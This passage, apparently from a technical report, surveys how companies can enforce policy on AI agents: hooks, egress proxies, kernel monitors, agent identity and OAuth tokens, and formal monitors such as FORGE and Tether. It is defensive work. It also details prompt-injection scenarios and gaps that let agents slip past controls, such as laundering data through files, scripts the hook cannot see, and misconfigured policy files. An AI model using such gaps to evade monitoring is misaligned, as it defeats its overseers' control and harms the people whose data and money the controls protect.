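Developers can't turn off hooks that arrive this way. An administrator can also set `allowManagedHooksOnly`, which blocks the hooks that developers, projects and most plug-ins add. The lock has some gaps, though, and a few are easy to create by accident:

- By default, Claude Code uses the highest-ranked source of managed settings and ignores nearly everything in the others. Suppose Fernhill puts its refund hook in a file on each laptop, and later someone uses the web console to choose a default model. The console outranks the file, so the hook stops running. Claude Code shows no warning, although its status command names the source it skipped. Administrators can tell it to merge the sources instead.
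- If the managed file contains invalid JSON, Claude Code refuses to start. But if the operating system won't let Claude Code read the file, and no other managed source exists, it starts without the policy. An administrator who protects the file by making it readable only to the root user has switched it off.
- A developer with administrator rights can edit the file. Device-management software can restore it on a schedule, which leaves a window in between.
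- The settings bind only Claude Code, and a developer can open a different coding tool.

Codex has a similar file, requirements.toml, which also has a switch for ignoring everyone else's hooks. According to OpenAI's *Managed configuration*, Codex enforces the hook settings in this file but doesn't deliver the scripts they refer to, so Fernhill would have to install and update those separately. Codex can also download its requirements from OpenAI's servers, but if the download fails and it has no valid saved copy, it continues without them. A second copy of the requirements in the laptop's system directory would still apply.

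### Egress proxies

An egress proxy doesn't depend on the harness. Fernhill's network administrators would direct outgoing web traffic through the proxy and block every other route, because a program that ignores the proxy setting could otherwise connect directly.

Most connections are encrypted, so the proxy can normally see the name of the destination but little of the content. To read requests, the proxy has to decrypt them. This requires installing a company certificate on every machine so that programs accept the proxy in place of the real site, though some programs still reject the certificate.

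Even when a proxy can read a request, the request doesn't include the original tool call. A $640 refund might appear as a message to the payment service's /refunds address with the amount 64000. The proxy would have no tool name, no schema stating that the amount is in cents, and no record of what the customer wrote. Somebody would have to map each service's requests to their meanings and update the mapping whenever the service changed.

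Proxies are better at enforcing rules about destinations. Fernhill could block its laptops from reaching the payment service, whichever script tried. The rule on customer records is harder to enforce this way, because when the coding assistant pastes customer data into a public bug report, the request goes to a site that developers use every day. A proxy that reads the request body might recognise rows from the customer table, but probably not after a script has compressed them.

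Coding agents now include network controls of this kind. *Codex CLI Network Security* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a managed proxy in Codex that works with an operating-system sandbox to apply the company's rules to network calls from subprocesses, including fix.py, which the hook couldn't analyse. OpenAI lets administrators list allowed and denied domains centrally, and denials take precedence. Claude Code's managed settings have similar lists, which fail closed. If any entry in the denied list is invalid, Anthropic withholds the managed allowed list until someone fixes the entry.

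A separate proxy also fails closed if it's the agent's only route to the network. When the proxy is down, a cloud-based agent can't reach its tools, or even its model.

### Kernel monitors and ActPlane

The kernel is the core of an operating system. To open a file, start another program or connect to a network, a program has to make a request to the kernel, known as a system call. A monitor in the kernel can therefore detect when a script does any of these things, however the agent came to run it.

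On Linux, such monitors usually use eBPF, which lets an administrator load small programs into a running kernel. The kernel checks that each program is safe, then runs it whenever a chosen event occurs, such as a process opening a file. None of this requires changing the kernel or the monitored application, as Kashyap, Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues explain in *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026). Some eBPF programs only watch, while others can block an operation before it happens.

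Installing a kernel monitor takes administrator rights on the machine, and someone with those rights can remove it. Errico rates kernel monitors as the hardest design to bypass, because an agent would need to exploit the kernel or run somewhere else. At Fernhill, a monitor would suit the service agent if the agent runs on a Linux server, but it would be no use on a developer's Mac.

ActPlane (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses eBPF to apply rules to everything an agent does on a machine, including the programs it starts. One example in the paper stops an agent from committing code unless the tests have passed since the last edit. To enforce such rules, the kernel has to track earlier events, which ActPlane does with labels.

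Fernhill could label its customer data folder. A script that reads a file in the folder acquires the label, and so does any file the script writes and any program that later reads that file. A rule can then block labelled programs from connecting to outside addresses, even if they never opened the folder.

A rule can have one of three effects: "block" refuses the operation before it happens, "kill" ends the offending process just after the operation, and "notify" lets the operation proceed and sends the agent advice. Each rule also includes a written reason, which a hook in the harness passes to the model because the kernel's own error message wouldn't show what the model did wrong.

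Zheng and colleagues also studied the instruction files in 64 popular software projects and found 1,361 policies for coding agents. About 45% concerned events that ActPlane can check. Another 38% required reading the contents of files, and the rest were about things like reasoning and tone. Only 26% of the policies in the first two groups included everything an enforcement system would need. A rule to "run the test suite", for example, doesn't include the command.

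This is a problem for central enforcement, since a security team can't know the test command for every project. ActPlane therefore lets the agent write the local rules. An administrator loads the company's rules before the agent starts, and the agent can then add restrictions but can't weaken the ones it inherited. An attacker who takes over the agent could get it to write useless local rules, but the company's rules would still apply.

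### How ActPlane performed

In the main test, Zheng and colleagues took 38 rules from 15 projects and generated five sequences of agent actions for each rule. Two sequences obeyed the rule and three broke it, one through a direct tool call, one through a script, and one through a file that looked harmless. The researchers scored each system on whether it left compliant work alone and brought the agent back into compliance after a violation.

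ActPlane got 75.8% of the sequences right. A set of text patterns, a data-flow tracker working on tool calls, and a language model that judged each tool call all scored between 45% and 49%. These three did about as well as ActPlane on direct violations but caught almost none of the indirect ones. Two-thirds of the benchmark's violations were indirect by design, so ActPlane's lead would be smaller for an agent that rarely writes scripts.

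The agent complied after 98% of detections when it received the reason, but after only 31% when the same kernel engine gave no explanation. The engine detected nearly as many violations without explanations (75% instead of 77%). ActPlane also wrongly interfered with 18 of the 76 compliant sequences, almost always because a rule was too broad. Detection rose to 95% after the rule-writing model received feedback on what it had missed and revised its rules once. That test used the same violations, so it is only weak evidence of how well the rules would detect new ones.

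A second test used 361 workplace tasks that could be completed only by doing something unsafe, such as leaking a password. The agent behaved unsafely in 106 of them without ActPlane and in 28 with it, a 74% reduction. A model wrote the rules for each task in advance from the task's description. That description asked for the harmful action, which gave much clearer warning than an attack hidden in a customer's email would. ActPlane also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it.

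Some of the 28 failures happened inside another service, for example when the agent changed a database in a separate container. Fernhill's refunds also happen inside another service, so a monitor on the service agent's machine would detect the connection to the payment service but not the refund.

The gains were smaller on real coding tasks. Zheng and colleagues chose the 21 tasks, out of 217 in an existing benchmark, that had rules ActPlane could check. Scores for following the user's instructions rose by 9.9 points, but compliance scores rose by only 2.8.

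The reported overhead of 1.9% to 8.4% comes from two workloads on a 24-core desktop processor:

| Workload | Active rules | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of 68 agent tool actions | 32 | 1.9% |
| Building the Linux kernel | 32 | 6.5% |
| Highest overhead reported, on kernel builds | 100 | 8.4% |

Building the kernel starts many processes and opens many files, so it's close to a worst case. Opening a file took 0.58 microseconds without ActPlane and 13.4 with 100 rules, a large relative increase but not a noticeable one next to a model that takes seconds to respond. No rule fired in any of these measurements, so they include the overhead of monitoring but not the time an agent spends reading a refusal and trying something else.

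### What the kernel can't decide

Errico argues that a kernel monitor can't enforce a full policy alone. In the specification, an action is "forbidden" if it is wrong in every circumstance, like deleting a production database. All other decisions depend on context. The rules may allow an action that makes no sense in the current session, or prohibit one that the user plainly asked for. Sometimes the system needs more information before it can decide.

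A system call contains very little context about an agent's action. It might show that a process connected to an address and sent 900 encrypted bytes, but not that the bytes were an email, who would receive it, or whether a customer had requested it. Errico concludes that a kernel monitor can block known bad destinations and protected files but can't evaluate other actions. Under AARM, vendors can't claim conformance for a product that relies only on kernel monitoring. Errico recommends using a kernel monitor as a backstop behind a gateway, wrapper or vendor hook.

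ActPlane's labels let the kernel detect when an agent sends data out after reading sensitive files, so Errico overstates part of this argument in writing that the kernel can't do so without help from the application. *ClawLess* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparable rule that removes an agent's outgoing connections once it has read a sensitive file. The system runs the agent in a container, where a substitute kernel handles most of the agent's system calls, so it also shields the real kernel from attack.

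The argument is stronger for meaning and intent. Fernhill's service agent might email a customer the details of her own order or the whole customer table. In both cases, a process that has read customer data sends encrypted bytes to the same mail server. A kernel rule that blocks the email containing the table will also block the one containing her order details, which the agent needs to send to do its job.

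Kashyap and colleagues try to supply the missing context with Argus, which attaches to an existing agent and compares its system calls with what the user asked for. It settles common cases with fixed checks and uses semantic analysis for the others. When it finds a violation, it stops only the subprocess responsible and lets the agent replan. In a benchmark with 126 attack runs, it blocked 74.1% of attacks on average, with a range of 61.1% to 100% depending on the agent's model.

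Argus gets its context from outside the system calls, which supports Errico's main point. It solves a different problem from Fernhill's because it derives its policy from each user's request, and that policy would allow an $800 refund if the customer asked for one.

### Agents on a vendor's servers

None of these designs can be used to inspect the inside of Fernhill's sales agent, so Fernhill would need a hook from the vendor. Errico argues that vendors should treat governance as another kind of extension. Many already let customers add tools that give an agent new abilities, so they could also let them add a policy service that restricts it.

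AARM requires the hook to wait for the customer's decision and to pass along at least the tool, the operation, its parameters, the user and the session. The vendor must be able to carry out all five decisions. Customers must be able to get records for their own audits and choose to have calls refused when their policy service doesn't respond in time. The specification doesn't define a message format, so two conforming vendors could need separate integrations.

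Errico recognises that vendors have little reason to build such hooks until customers demand them, and that customers can't easily do so without a standard to cite. If the vendor did add a hook, Fernhill could test whether the sales agent calls Fernhill's policy service for ordinary database queries, but it couldn't confirm that the vendor had covered every tool.

Even products from one vendor can get their policies from different places. Anthropic's cloud sessions of Claude Code don't read the policy file on a developer's laptop, so their rules have to come from the server. Cowork sessions, which also run on Claude Code, never fetch the server-managed settings from Anthropic's web console. Cowork sessions on a user's own machine read the laptop's policy by default, but remote ones have no device policy to read. A company that set hooks through the policy file on every laptop could therefore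 still have sessions running without them.

The table compares the interception points, with the gateway included for reference.

| Interception point | What it sees | What somebody must install | Who owns it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Tool names, arguments and results, for calls sent through it | A server, and its address in each agent's settings | The team that runs the gateway |
| Wrapper or callback | Tool calls, the user's request, the conversation and the agent's memory | Code in the agent or in a library it imports | The agent's team, or the library's |
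| Coding-agent hook | Tool names and arguments, but not what a script does once it runs | A settings entry, plus a script or policy service | Administrators if the settings are managed, otherwise the developer |
| Egress proxy | Destinations, and the bodies of requests it can decrypt | A proxy, a block on other routes and, for bodies, a certificate on each machine | Network administrators |
| Kernel monitor | Programs, files and connections, but not encrypted content or what the user wanted | A privileged program on a Linux machine | The machine's administrators |
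| Vendor hook | Whatever the vendor passes on | A hook in the vendor's service and a policy service for the customer | The vendor owns the hook, and the customer owns the rules |

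## Documented designs: agent identity and credentials

A policy check at any of these points starts with a description of the call, including which agent is making it. A $300 refund is routine for Fernhill's service agent and a mistake for its coding assistant, even if the tool, order number and amount are the same. If the decision point can't distinguish the two agents, no rule will give the right answer for both.

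### Four identities in one call

Suppose Maria, a salesperson, asks the sales agent to list her customers in Norway, and the agent queries Fernhill's database. That query involves four identities:

| Identity | In this call | What a rule can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| User | Maria | Return only the customers Maria may see |
| Agent | The sales agent | Forbid bulk exports, whoever asks for them |
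| Session | This conversation | Remember that the agent has read customer data |
| Service account | The database login behind the query | Set an outer limit on what any caller can do |

Some calls have no user. The service agent answers emails at night with no employee present, so it acts on its own behalf. The customer who wrote the email doesn't count as a user here, because she has no permissions at Fernhill for the agent to use.

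A coding assistant acts for a developer, often with the developer's own login. Okta, which sells identity and login software, describes a developer who pastes GitHub and Slack tokens into an agent's configuration file. Nobody can then tell the agent's actions from the developer's. By contrast, some agents' tokens identify a machine but no person. According to Okta's *Securing the agentic enterprise*, this is the case for agents that teams run on AgentCore without registering them with the company's identity provider, the service that handles staff logins, as teams often do.

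Knowing who the user is isn't enough to decide what an agent may do either. Maria may be entitled to open any customer's record, but she opens only a few a day, and an agent with her login could read them all in minutes. Millstone and colleagues argue that an agent with a person's credential gains that person's access without the judgement that normally limits its use. A sensible rule therefore allows an action only if Maria and the sales agent are each permitted to take it.

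### How a platform binds an identity

In the design by Millstone and colleagues, the platform attaches an agent's identity outside the call's arguments, and the proxy uses that identity to find the agent's policy. The data owner sets the most that any agent may do, and each agent's policy can only narrow that limit. If the identity check fails, the proxy refuses the call.

An agent that passes the check but has no policy of its own gets everything the owner allows. If Fernhill registered a new marketing agent and forgot to write its policy, that agent could issue refunds up to the owner's limit.

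An agent can prove its identity to a gateway with a certificate. The platform that starts the agent gives it a short-lived certificate containing its name, along with a matching private key. When the agent connects, it uses the key to prove that the certificate is its own, and the gateway reads the name from the certificate. A prompt injection that changes the model's requests can't change that name.

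This works less well on a laptop, where the coding assistant can read most of the developer's files. If those include another program's private key, a script could present that program's certificate. The key has to be somewhere the assistant's tools can't reach, such as a security chip.

Standards for agent identity are still drafts. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) wrote *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, and an IETF working group has since adopted it. The draft applies existing identity standards to agents instead of inventing new ones. SecureW2's *The IETF Just Told AI Agents to Get Certificates* reports that the March version called static API keys "an antipattern for agent identity". These keys are fixed strings that anyone with a copy can use.

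The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage and plans a demonstration project. In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked how organisations should identify and control agents in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper drew more than 600 responses.

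### The same refund with a shared key and a bound identity

Suppose Fernhill's agents all reach the payment server through a gateway with one key, which belongs to a service account called fernhill-agents. Finance wants only the service agent to issue refunds.

A customer writes that a stove arrived dented, and the service agent requests a $300 refund. The gateway checks with the decision point whether fernhill-agents may refund $300. The decision point has to approve the request, or no customer would get a refund. An hour later, the coding assistant tests a script for Dan, a developer, and the script requests a $300 refund on a real order. The gateway sends the same query about fernhill-agents, and the decision point approves this refund too.

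Fernhill could add an "agent" argument to the refund tool. But if the coding assistant copied its script from the service agent's code, the script would send the service agent's name, without any attacker being involved. Binding an identity to each agent gives different results:

| Request for a $300 refund | Shared key | Bound identity |
|---|---|---|
| Service agent, answering a customer | Caller is fernhill-agents: allow | Caller is service-agent: allow |
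| Coding assistant, testing a script | Caller is fernhill-agents: allow | Caller is coding-assistant, for Dan: deny |
| The same script, with "service-agent" in its arguments | Caller is fernhill-agents: allow | Caller is coding-assistant, for Dan: deny |

### Access tokens in MCP

MCP's authorisation rules build on OAuth, a family of standards that let a program act for someone without that person's password. An authorisation server issues an access token, and the program presents it with each request.

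Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), an MCP server refuses a client that connects without a token and points it to the right authorisation server. The client must name the MCP server when it requests a token. Once the user approves, the client attaches the token to every request. The MCP server must reject any token issued for a different server.

This check limits the damage a malicious server can do. If the coding assistant connects to a malicious documentation server, that server receives a token that the payment server won't accept. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also forbids a server from passing the client's token on to another service. If Fernhill's order server needs to query the warehouse system, it has to get a separate token.

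Tabata (2026) explains in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that the July release mostly clarified established OAuth practice. Authorisation remains optional, and the rules cover only HTTP connections. A tool server that runs as a local program should take its credentials from its environment, which can mean a settings file readable by the coding assistant.

A token lists its permissions as scopes, which are short labels such as "refunds:write". If a call needs more than the token covers, the server can name the missing scopes, and the client can request a token that includes them. The server may choose those scopes based on the call's arguments, so Fernhill's payment server could require "refunds:large" for refunds above $500. But the scope would cover any large refund, not just the one that prompted the request.

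Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension published as RFC 9396, can be more exact. Instead of a label, the client sends structured details:

```
"authorization_details": [{
  "type": "refund",
  "actions": ["issue"],
  "order": "5120",
  "amount": "640.00"
}]
```

The authorisation server could show these details to a manager and then issue a token for this refund only. Millstone and colleagues point out that such mechanisms help when the authorisation service has access to the agent's assignment and every backend can enforce the result. A payment server that didn't check the order number and amount would accept the token for any refund. The extension isn't among the OAuth standards that MCP's rules are based on.

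### Token exchange and delegation

A token can also name both the user and the agent. Under OAuth's token exchange standard, RFC 8693, a program gives the authorisation server a token it already has and receives a new one for a different service. It can send one token for the person it acts for and another for itself. If the sales agent did this for Maria, the new token might contain:

```
{
  "sub": "maria",
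  "aud": "customer-database",
  "act": { "sub": "sales-agent" }
}
```

Here "sub" is the person, "aud" is the service that should accept the token, and "act" is the program acting for her. The standard also allows impersonation, in which the token names only Maria. The database then can't distinguish her from the agent, so impersonation doesn't work for policies that have separate rules for agents.

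MCP doesn't specify how a tool server should get such a token. tianpan.co's *OAuth in MCP* (2026) notes that the protocol forbids forwarding the client's token but leaves developers to work out how a server should act for the user.

There is more agreement on how a client gets access to the tool server itself. An MCP extension called Enterprise-Managed Authorization, which became stable in June according to WorkOS, moves that decision to the company's identity provider. mcp.directory's *MCP Enterprise-Managed Authorization, Explained (2026)* sets out the exchange, which for Dan would go like this:

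1. Dan logs in to Fernhill's identity provider as usual.
2. The coding assistant asks the provider for access to a particular MCP server, and the provider checks company policy.
3. If policy allows it, the provider signs a statement that Dan may reach this server through this client. The statement is valid for about five minutes.
4. The assistant trades the statement for an access token from the MCP server's own authorisation server.

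Fernhill could use this to refuse the coding assistant a token for the payment server without changing anything on the laptops. But the provider only decides whether to allow a connection, not each call made over it, so Fernhill would still need a gateway or another check to enforce the $500 limit. The exchange also begins with a person logging in, which suits the coding assistant better than the service agent.

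Someone also has to program the token exchange. Anthropic has built it into Claude Code, but developers following Okta's instructions for its own token exchange on AgentCore add it to the agent's code.

Delegation gets harder when agents call other agents. Okta (2026) gives the example of a sales agent that triggers a finance agent. Okta sells a product that records the whole chain of agents in the token. Under RFC 8693, a token can list earlier agents in its "act" claim, but services must ignore them when deciding on access, so the list is mainly useful for auditing. If the finance agent requested a refund, the payment server would consider the finance agent and the user, but not the sales agent.

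Millstone and colleagues' system governs a downstream call only if the platform has bound the calling agent's identity, and it doesn't secure messages between agents. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Xue, 2026) proposes combining several OAuth extensions to cover longer chains, but it is an individual draft.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that uses its authority for someone who lacks that authority, usually because it has been tricked. The finance agent would be a confused deputy if the sales agent could get it to issue refunds that the sales agent wasn't allowed to issue itself. Fernhill's service agent becomes one whenever someone uses an email to get it to refund another customer's order.

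Better proof of the agent's identity wouldn't stop this, because the right agent is making the call. The policy must also account for whose request the agent is handling. Fernhill's mail system could verify the sender's address and attach it to the session where the model can't edit it. A rule could then require that the order belong to that address.

Gateways can be confused deputies as well. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes an attack on MCP proxies that use one fixed client ID at an outside service for all their clients. If Fernhill ran such a proxy in front of GitHub, the attack could go as follows:

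1. Dan approves the proxy's access to his GitHub account, and GitHub sets a cookie so that it needn't ask him again.
2. An attacker registers a malicious client with the proxy and sends Dan a link.
3. Dan clicks the link. GitHub recognises the proxy's ID and the cookie, and approves the request without asking him.
4. The proxy sends an authorisation code to the attacker's address, and the attacker trades it for access to Dan's account.

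To prevent this, the proxy must get Dan's consent for each newly registered client before it contacts GitHub. The July release deprecated the automatic registration used in step 2, but proxies that still offer it remain exposed.

### Gateways that hold the keys

In credential brokering, the gateway holds the tools' keys instead of the agent, which only has to prove its own identity. In July, Okta announced Agent Gateway, a product of this kind, as a research release.

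When an agent calls a tool through this gateway, Okta verifies the agent and the user behind it, checks the agent's policies, and obtains a short-lived credential for the tool. It also logs the agent, the user and the outcome. Okta manages the OAuth consent for services such as GitHub and Slack. For applications that support it, Okta instead uses Cross App Access, its version of the identity-provider exchange.

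Okta says that 76% of AI applications are bought, not built, so customers often can't change the code. Its gateway requires no code changes, but the agent must be able to connect to an external MCP server, as Claude Code and Salesforce's Agentforce can. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *AI Agent Gateway* that Tuskira offers an open-source alternative that also keeps credentials out of agents' configuration files.

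Okta presents this isolation as a way to stop prompt injections from stealing credentials, and it should help with that. But an attacker who controls the agent's behaviour doesn't need the key if the gateway will use it at the agent's request. If a malicious email gets the service agent to issue a $450 refund, the refund still goes through. However, the attacker can't copy the payment key and use it from another computer, where Fernhill's policy wouldn't apply.

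Okta's claim that conventional gateways can't attribute calls to individual users is less convincing, because AgentCore's policies can already read a user's role from the login token.

Neither product can tell from identity alone whether a call fits what the user asked for. Okta plans to add authorisation based on intent in 2027, according to *Agent gateway lets Okta police AI agent runtime actions* (Anthony, 2026). How narrowly to set permissions without blocking legitimate work is an open research question.

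### The cost of a single key store

A broker makes it much easier to shut off an agent. Fernhill can revoke the coding assistant's access at the gateway, which blocks new connections without changing any keys or interrupting the other agents. If the assistant held its own access tokens, they might keep working until they expired.

Attribution depends on which credential the gateway sends onward. If it uses one service account for all refunds, the payment service's log will show only the gateway, and an investigator will have to match each refund to an entry in the gateway's log. A token that identifies both the user and the agent avoids this if the payment service can read it.

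The main drawback is that an attacker who takes over the gateway can use every tool behind it. Short-lived credentials offer less protection in this case, because the gateway needs a lasting secret to obtain new ones, and the attacker could use that too. Millstone and colleagues exclude a compromised proxy from their threat model, and Okta's announcement deals with theft from agents, not from Okta. A gateway outage could also stop every agent at once. Thiemann's *Oktane '26 brings clarity to AI agent identity security* lists identity resilience and the proliferation of gateways among the industry's emerging concerns. Adding gateways spreads the risk but creates more stores of keys to protect.

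A broker is probably still better for Fernhill than leaving keys in plain files on dozens of laptops, where coding assistants can read them. Fernhill can also limit what a break-in would expose by giving the gateway keys with fewer permissions. The payment service could issue a key that works only for refunds, up to a daily total, and the database could issue one that can't export the whole customer table. The services would enforce those limits even if an attacker controlled the gateway.

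## Formal results: what a policy outside the agent can guarantee

Once Fernhill has enforcement points and a reliable identity for each agent, it can work out what its policy guarantees. Testing shows only that the policy stopped the attacks somebody tried. A proof can cover every request an agent could make, but it applies to a mathematical model, and someone has to make sure the real system meets the model's assumptions. The proofs and designs below treat the agent as a black box that may request anything, so they don't depend on how well it resists prompt injection.

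### Combining the owner's policy with an agent's

Several people may write rules about the same call. Legal might restrict access to Fernhill's customer database for every agent, and the sales team might add rules for its own agent. The system then needs to combine the rules in a way that never gives the sales agent more access than Legal intended.

Millstone and colleagues work this out for Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement (OBPE), the proxy design described earlier, in which an agent's policy can only narrow the data owner's limit. A connector translates each call into terms the policy uses, such as "list these customer records". A gate then denies, defers or permits the call. Every call starts out denied, and only an owner rule can make it eligible to proceed. Either the owner's policy or the agent's can then tighten the outcome. A deferred call waits for an outside decision and is denied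 if it expires before one arrives.

If the gate permits the call, the proxy can narrow the request before sending it, then remove records, fields or pieces of text from the response. At each stage, OBPE uses the most restrictive result from the rules that apply. If one rule permits a call and another defers it, OBPE defers the call. A record must pass every filter, a field must be on every list of allowed fields, and the smallest cap applies.

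Suppose Legal caps queries at 100 records, the sales agent's policy caps them at 20, and the agent asks for 50. The proxy returns min(100, 20, 50) = 20 records. A sales cap looser than Legal's has no effect, so if the sales team had set its cap at 200, the agent would get min(100, 200, 50) = 50 records. The proxy applies the cap again after the database responds, in case the database ignored the requested limit.

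Millstone and colleagues prove that the order in which rules match makes no difference. They combine rules by taking the minimum of the numbers and keeping only the fields that appear on every list, and both operations give the same result in any order. Legal and the sales team can therefore load their rules in either order.

An agent's policy also provably can't widen the owner's ceiling. The owner's policy alone would allow anything that the two policies allow together. This is because each rule in the agent's policy adds another number to the minimum or another list to the overlap, which can't expand the result.

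The theorem compares what the policies allow, not the rows a query returns. If the sales team limits its agent to Norwegian customers, the agent may receive 20 people who weren't among the first 50 in the unfiltered list, but Legal's policy already allowed the agent to see each of them.

Adding a restriction can never expand what an agent is allowed to do, but someone can expand it by adding a permit to the owner's policy. The theorems therefore wouldn't protect Fernhill if a colleague with access to that policy added a permit for every action, which is the mistake that let the $800 refund through in Cedar.

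The results depend on five conditions, and Fernhill could break any of them by accident:

| Condition | How it could fail at Fernhill |
|---|---|
| The platform fixes the agent's identity, and every call and response passes through the proxy | The service agent still has an old database password |
| The rules and outside facts stay fixed while the proxy makes a decision | Finance changes the refund limit halfway through an evaluation |
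| Combined filters keep their meaning | The agent asks for "Norway or Sweden", the proxy adds "and assigned to Maria", and the database applies the addition only to Sweden |
| Removing or reducing a value makes a write safer | The payment service treats a refund with no amount as a full refund |
| A held call can't change or run twice | The system crashes after a manager's approval, then pays the refund again |

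The third failure occurred in the paper's own experiment. A faulty test backend mishandled queries that the proxy had combined, and in 65 trials it applied a broader filter than the policy required.

The first condition also requires the connector to expose every field the policy refers to, which is hard when tools don't describe their output. Millstone and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which only 234 of 1,856 tools on 100 popular MCP servers declared an output format. Fernhill would have to write and maintain descriptions for the rest.

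These are proofs on paper about a model, and the researchers used tests to connect the model to their code. The tests caught every deliberately introduced fault that changed the system's behaviour. The released code can hold a deferred call but can't resume it after approval. Only the company's private production system does that, so outsiders can't yet check the code that would pay an approved refund.

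### From single calls to sequences

As the rule on customer records shows, two calls that are each allowed can form a forbidden sequence. The released version of OBPE has no rules about call history. Dogwood does, and it could forbid outside emails for up to 24 hours after a customer lookup in the same session. But the service agent looks up an order before almost every reply, so this rule would stop it from answering customers. A better rule would depend on which data influenced each email.

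*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a monitor first circulated as PCAS, which tracks this influence. FORGE records every message, tool call and tool result in an event graph, with an edge from each event to any later event that may depend on it. A tool's result depends on the call that produced it, and a model's message depends on everything in the conversation the model was given. If two agents work at the same time and never exchange information, no edge connects one agent's events to the other's, whichever happened first.

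FORGE's policies are in Datalog, a language that derives new facts from known ones. The symbol `:-` means "if", and a comma means "and". The paper's main example looks like this:

```
Tainted(e)   :- UntrustedInput(e).
Tainted(e)   :- DependsOn(e, f), Tainted(f).
HasSecret(e) :- SensitiveInput(e).
HasSecret(e) :- DependsOn(e, f), HasSecret(f).
Deny(a)      :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
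```

At Fernhill, an attack might unfold as follows:

1. The service agent reads a customer's email that contains hidden instructions. FORGE records it as untrusted input.
2. The agent retrieves the customer table, which FORGE records as sensitive input.
3. The agent tries to email the table to an outside address. This action depends on both earlier events, so it is tainted and carries a secret, and the last rule denies it.

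The second and fourth rules are recursive, so they apply over any number of steps. If the agent had first summarised the table and then translated the summary, both labels would still have reached the email.

Before each decision, FORGE verifies the caller's credentials and waits until its record includes every event that could have influenced the action. A denial overrides any permission. Datalog guarantees that policy evaluation finishes with a single answer.

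Palumbo and colleagues write that an action doesn't run if the policy derives a denial, and that this guarantee holds "by construction". The paper doesn't include a machine-checked proof of the software. The guarantee requires complete mediation and "faithful observation", meaning the recorded events and edges match what happened. A missing edge can hide a leak, and an unnecessary one may block a harmless email. FORGE wraps two Python libraries for web requests and the functions that agent frameworks use to call tools, so it doesn't intercept network connections that code opens directly.

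### What FORGE costs in useful work

The example policy has the same problem as the Dogwood rule. It would block an ordinary reply to a customer, because her email is untrusted, her order is sensitive, and she is outside the company.

Palumbo and colleagues compared two policies on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which tool results contain text meant to redirect the agent. The stricter policy blocked any consequential action once the agent had untrusted text in its context. The other checked whether the user had asked for the action and whether its target came from an acceptable source. Both ran alongside a simple defence that repeats the user's request after each batch of tool results.

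| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the request | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| Repeating the request, with the stricter policy | 0.6% | 33.2% |
| Repeating the request, with checks on each action | 0.9% | 62.5% |

The monitor was the same in both cases, so the policy accounts for the 29-point difference in completed tasks. A similar policy at Fernhill could allow a reply if the mail system had verified the customer's address and the order belonged to her. Even under the better policy, the agent completed far fewer tasks than it did without FORGE.

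Enforcement did less harm when following the rules was part of the task. On a benchmark of customer-service tasks with detailed company policies, average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for an airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for a shop. When FORGE refused an action, it returned the reason, so the agent could correct itself. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) reports that PCAS, the earlier version of FORGE, raised policy compliance from 48% to 93%.

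With 32 agents running at once, the median policy decision took 0.19 milliseconds measured on the server and 0.72 milliseconds measured from the agent's side. Retrying after a refusal takes longer because the model has to respond again.

### Labels that follow data through files

Fernhill's coding assistant could get around a rule about tool calls by copying the customer table into an innocent-looking file and uploading that. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for agents that run shell commands. The monitor runs each command on a temporary layer over the file system, traces the command's system calls and holds its network requests at a proxy. It translates what it observes into 11 kinds of abstract action, such as read, copy and upload. It makes the changes permanent if the policy allows every action, and otherwise discards them.

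Tether remembers three things: a sensitivity label for each file and network address, a label for the data the agent has read so far, and the agent's privilege level. Adapted to Fernhill, the paper's main example goes like this:

1. The assistant uploads report.txt to GitHub. The file has a public label, so Tether allows it.
2. The assistant copies customers.csv over report.txt. Tether allows the copy and changes the label on report.txt to sensitive.
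3. The assistant runs the command from step 1 again, and Tether refuses it.

The result would be the same if the data had first passed through ten other files. Sistla and colleagues argue that Dogwood can follow only a fixed number of such copies, because it keeps a list of events instead of labels on files.

ActPlane, the kernel monitor described earlier, also labels files. Tether adds proofs written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Four of them apply to any policy in Tether's language:

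- Adding a permissive rule can't cancel an existing rule's denial.
- No local rule can bypass a policy that an administrator has marked as required.
- The order of the rules doesn't matter.
- A refused action leaves the labels and the agent's privileges unchanged.

The second property serves much the same purpose as OBPE's owner ceiling. Fernhill's security team could require a company policy everywhere and let each project add its own rules.

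Sistla and colleagues also proved seven properties of one 24-rule policy. One is that data labelled secret never enters the agent's context if none was there at the start. The proofs use induction to cover action sequences of any length, showing that if the property holds before an allowed action, it also holds afterwards. A language model helped write the proofs, but Lean would have rejected an invalid one. A company with a different policy would need new proofs.

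Everything else depends on the translation from system calls to abstract actions, but no proof covers it. The researchers tested it with randomly generated file operations and with an agent told to break the rules. The agent's attacks succeeded 40% of the time against an early version, and fixes over three iterations brought the rate down to zero. One gap involved hard links, which give a file a second name. Even a correct policy engine can allow a leak if it receives the wrong description of what happened.

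In replays of recorded coding sessions, Tether blocked all 344 attacks within its scope and wrongly stopped 74 of 1,590 harmless sessions (4.7%). Auto Mode, Claude Code's language-model monitor, caught 91.6% of the same attacks and wrongly stopped 9.7% of the harmless sessions. The comparison favours Tether somewhat, because its designers refined the policy using sessions from the benchmarks. They also left out sessions with background processes or database queries, and attacks that involve no forbidden flow of data, such as sabotaging code in a file the agent may edit.

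The database exclusion matters to Fernhill because its customer records are in a database. Tether can block the assistant from connecting to that database but can't yet track individual records that come out of it.

### What a monitor must remember across agents

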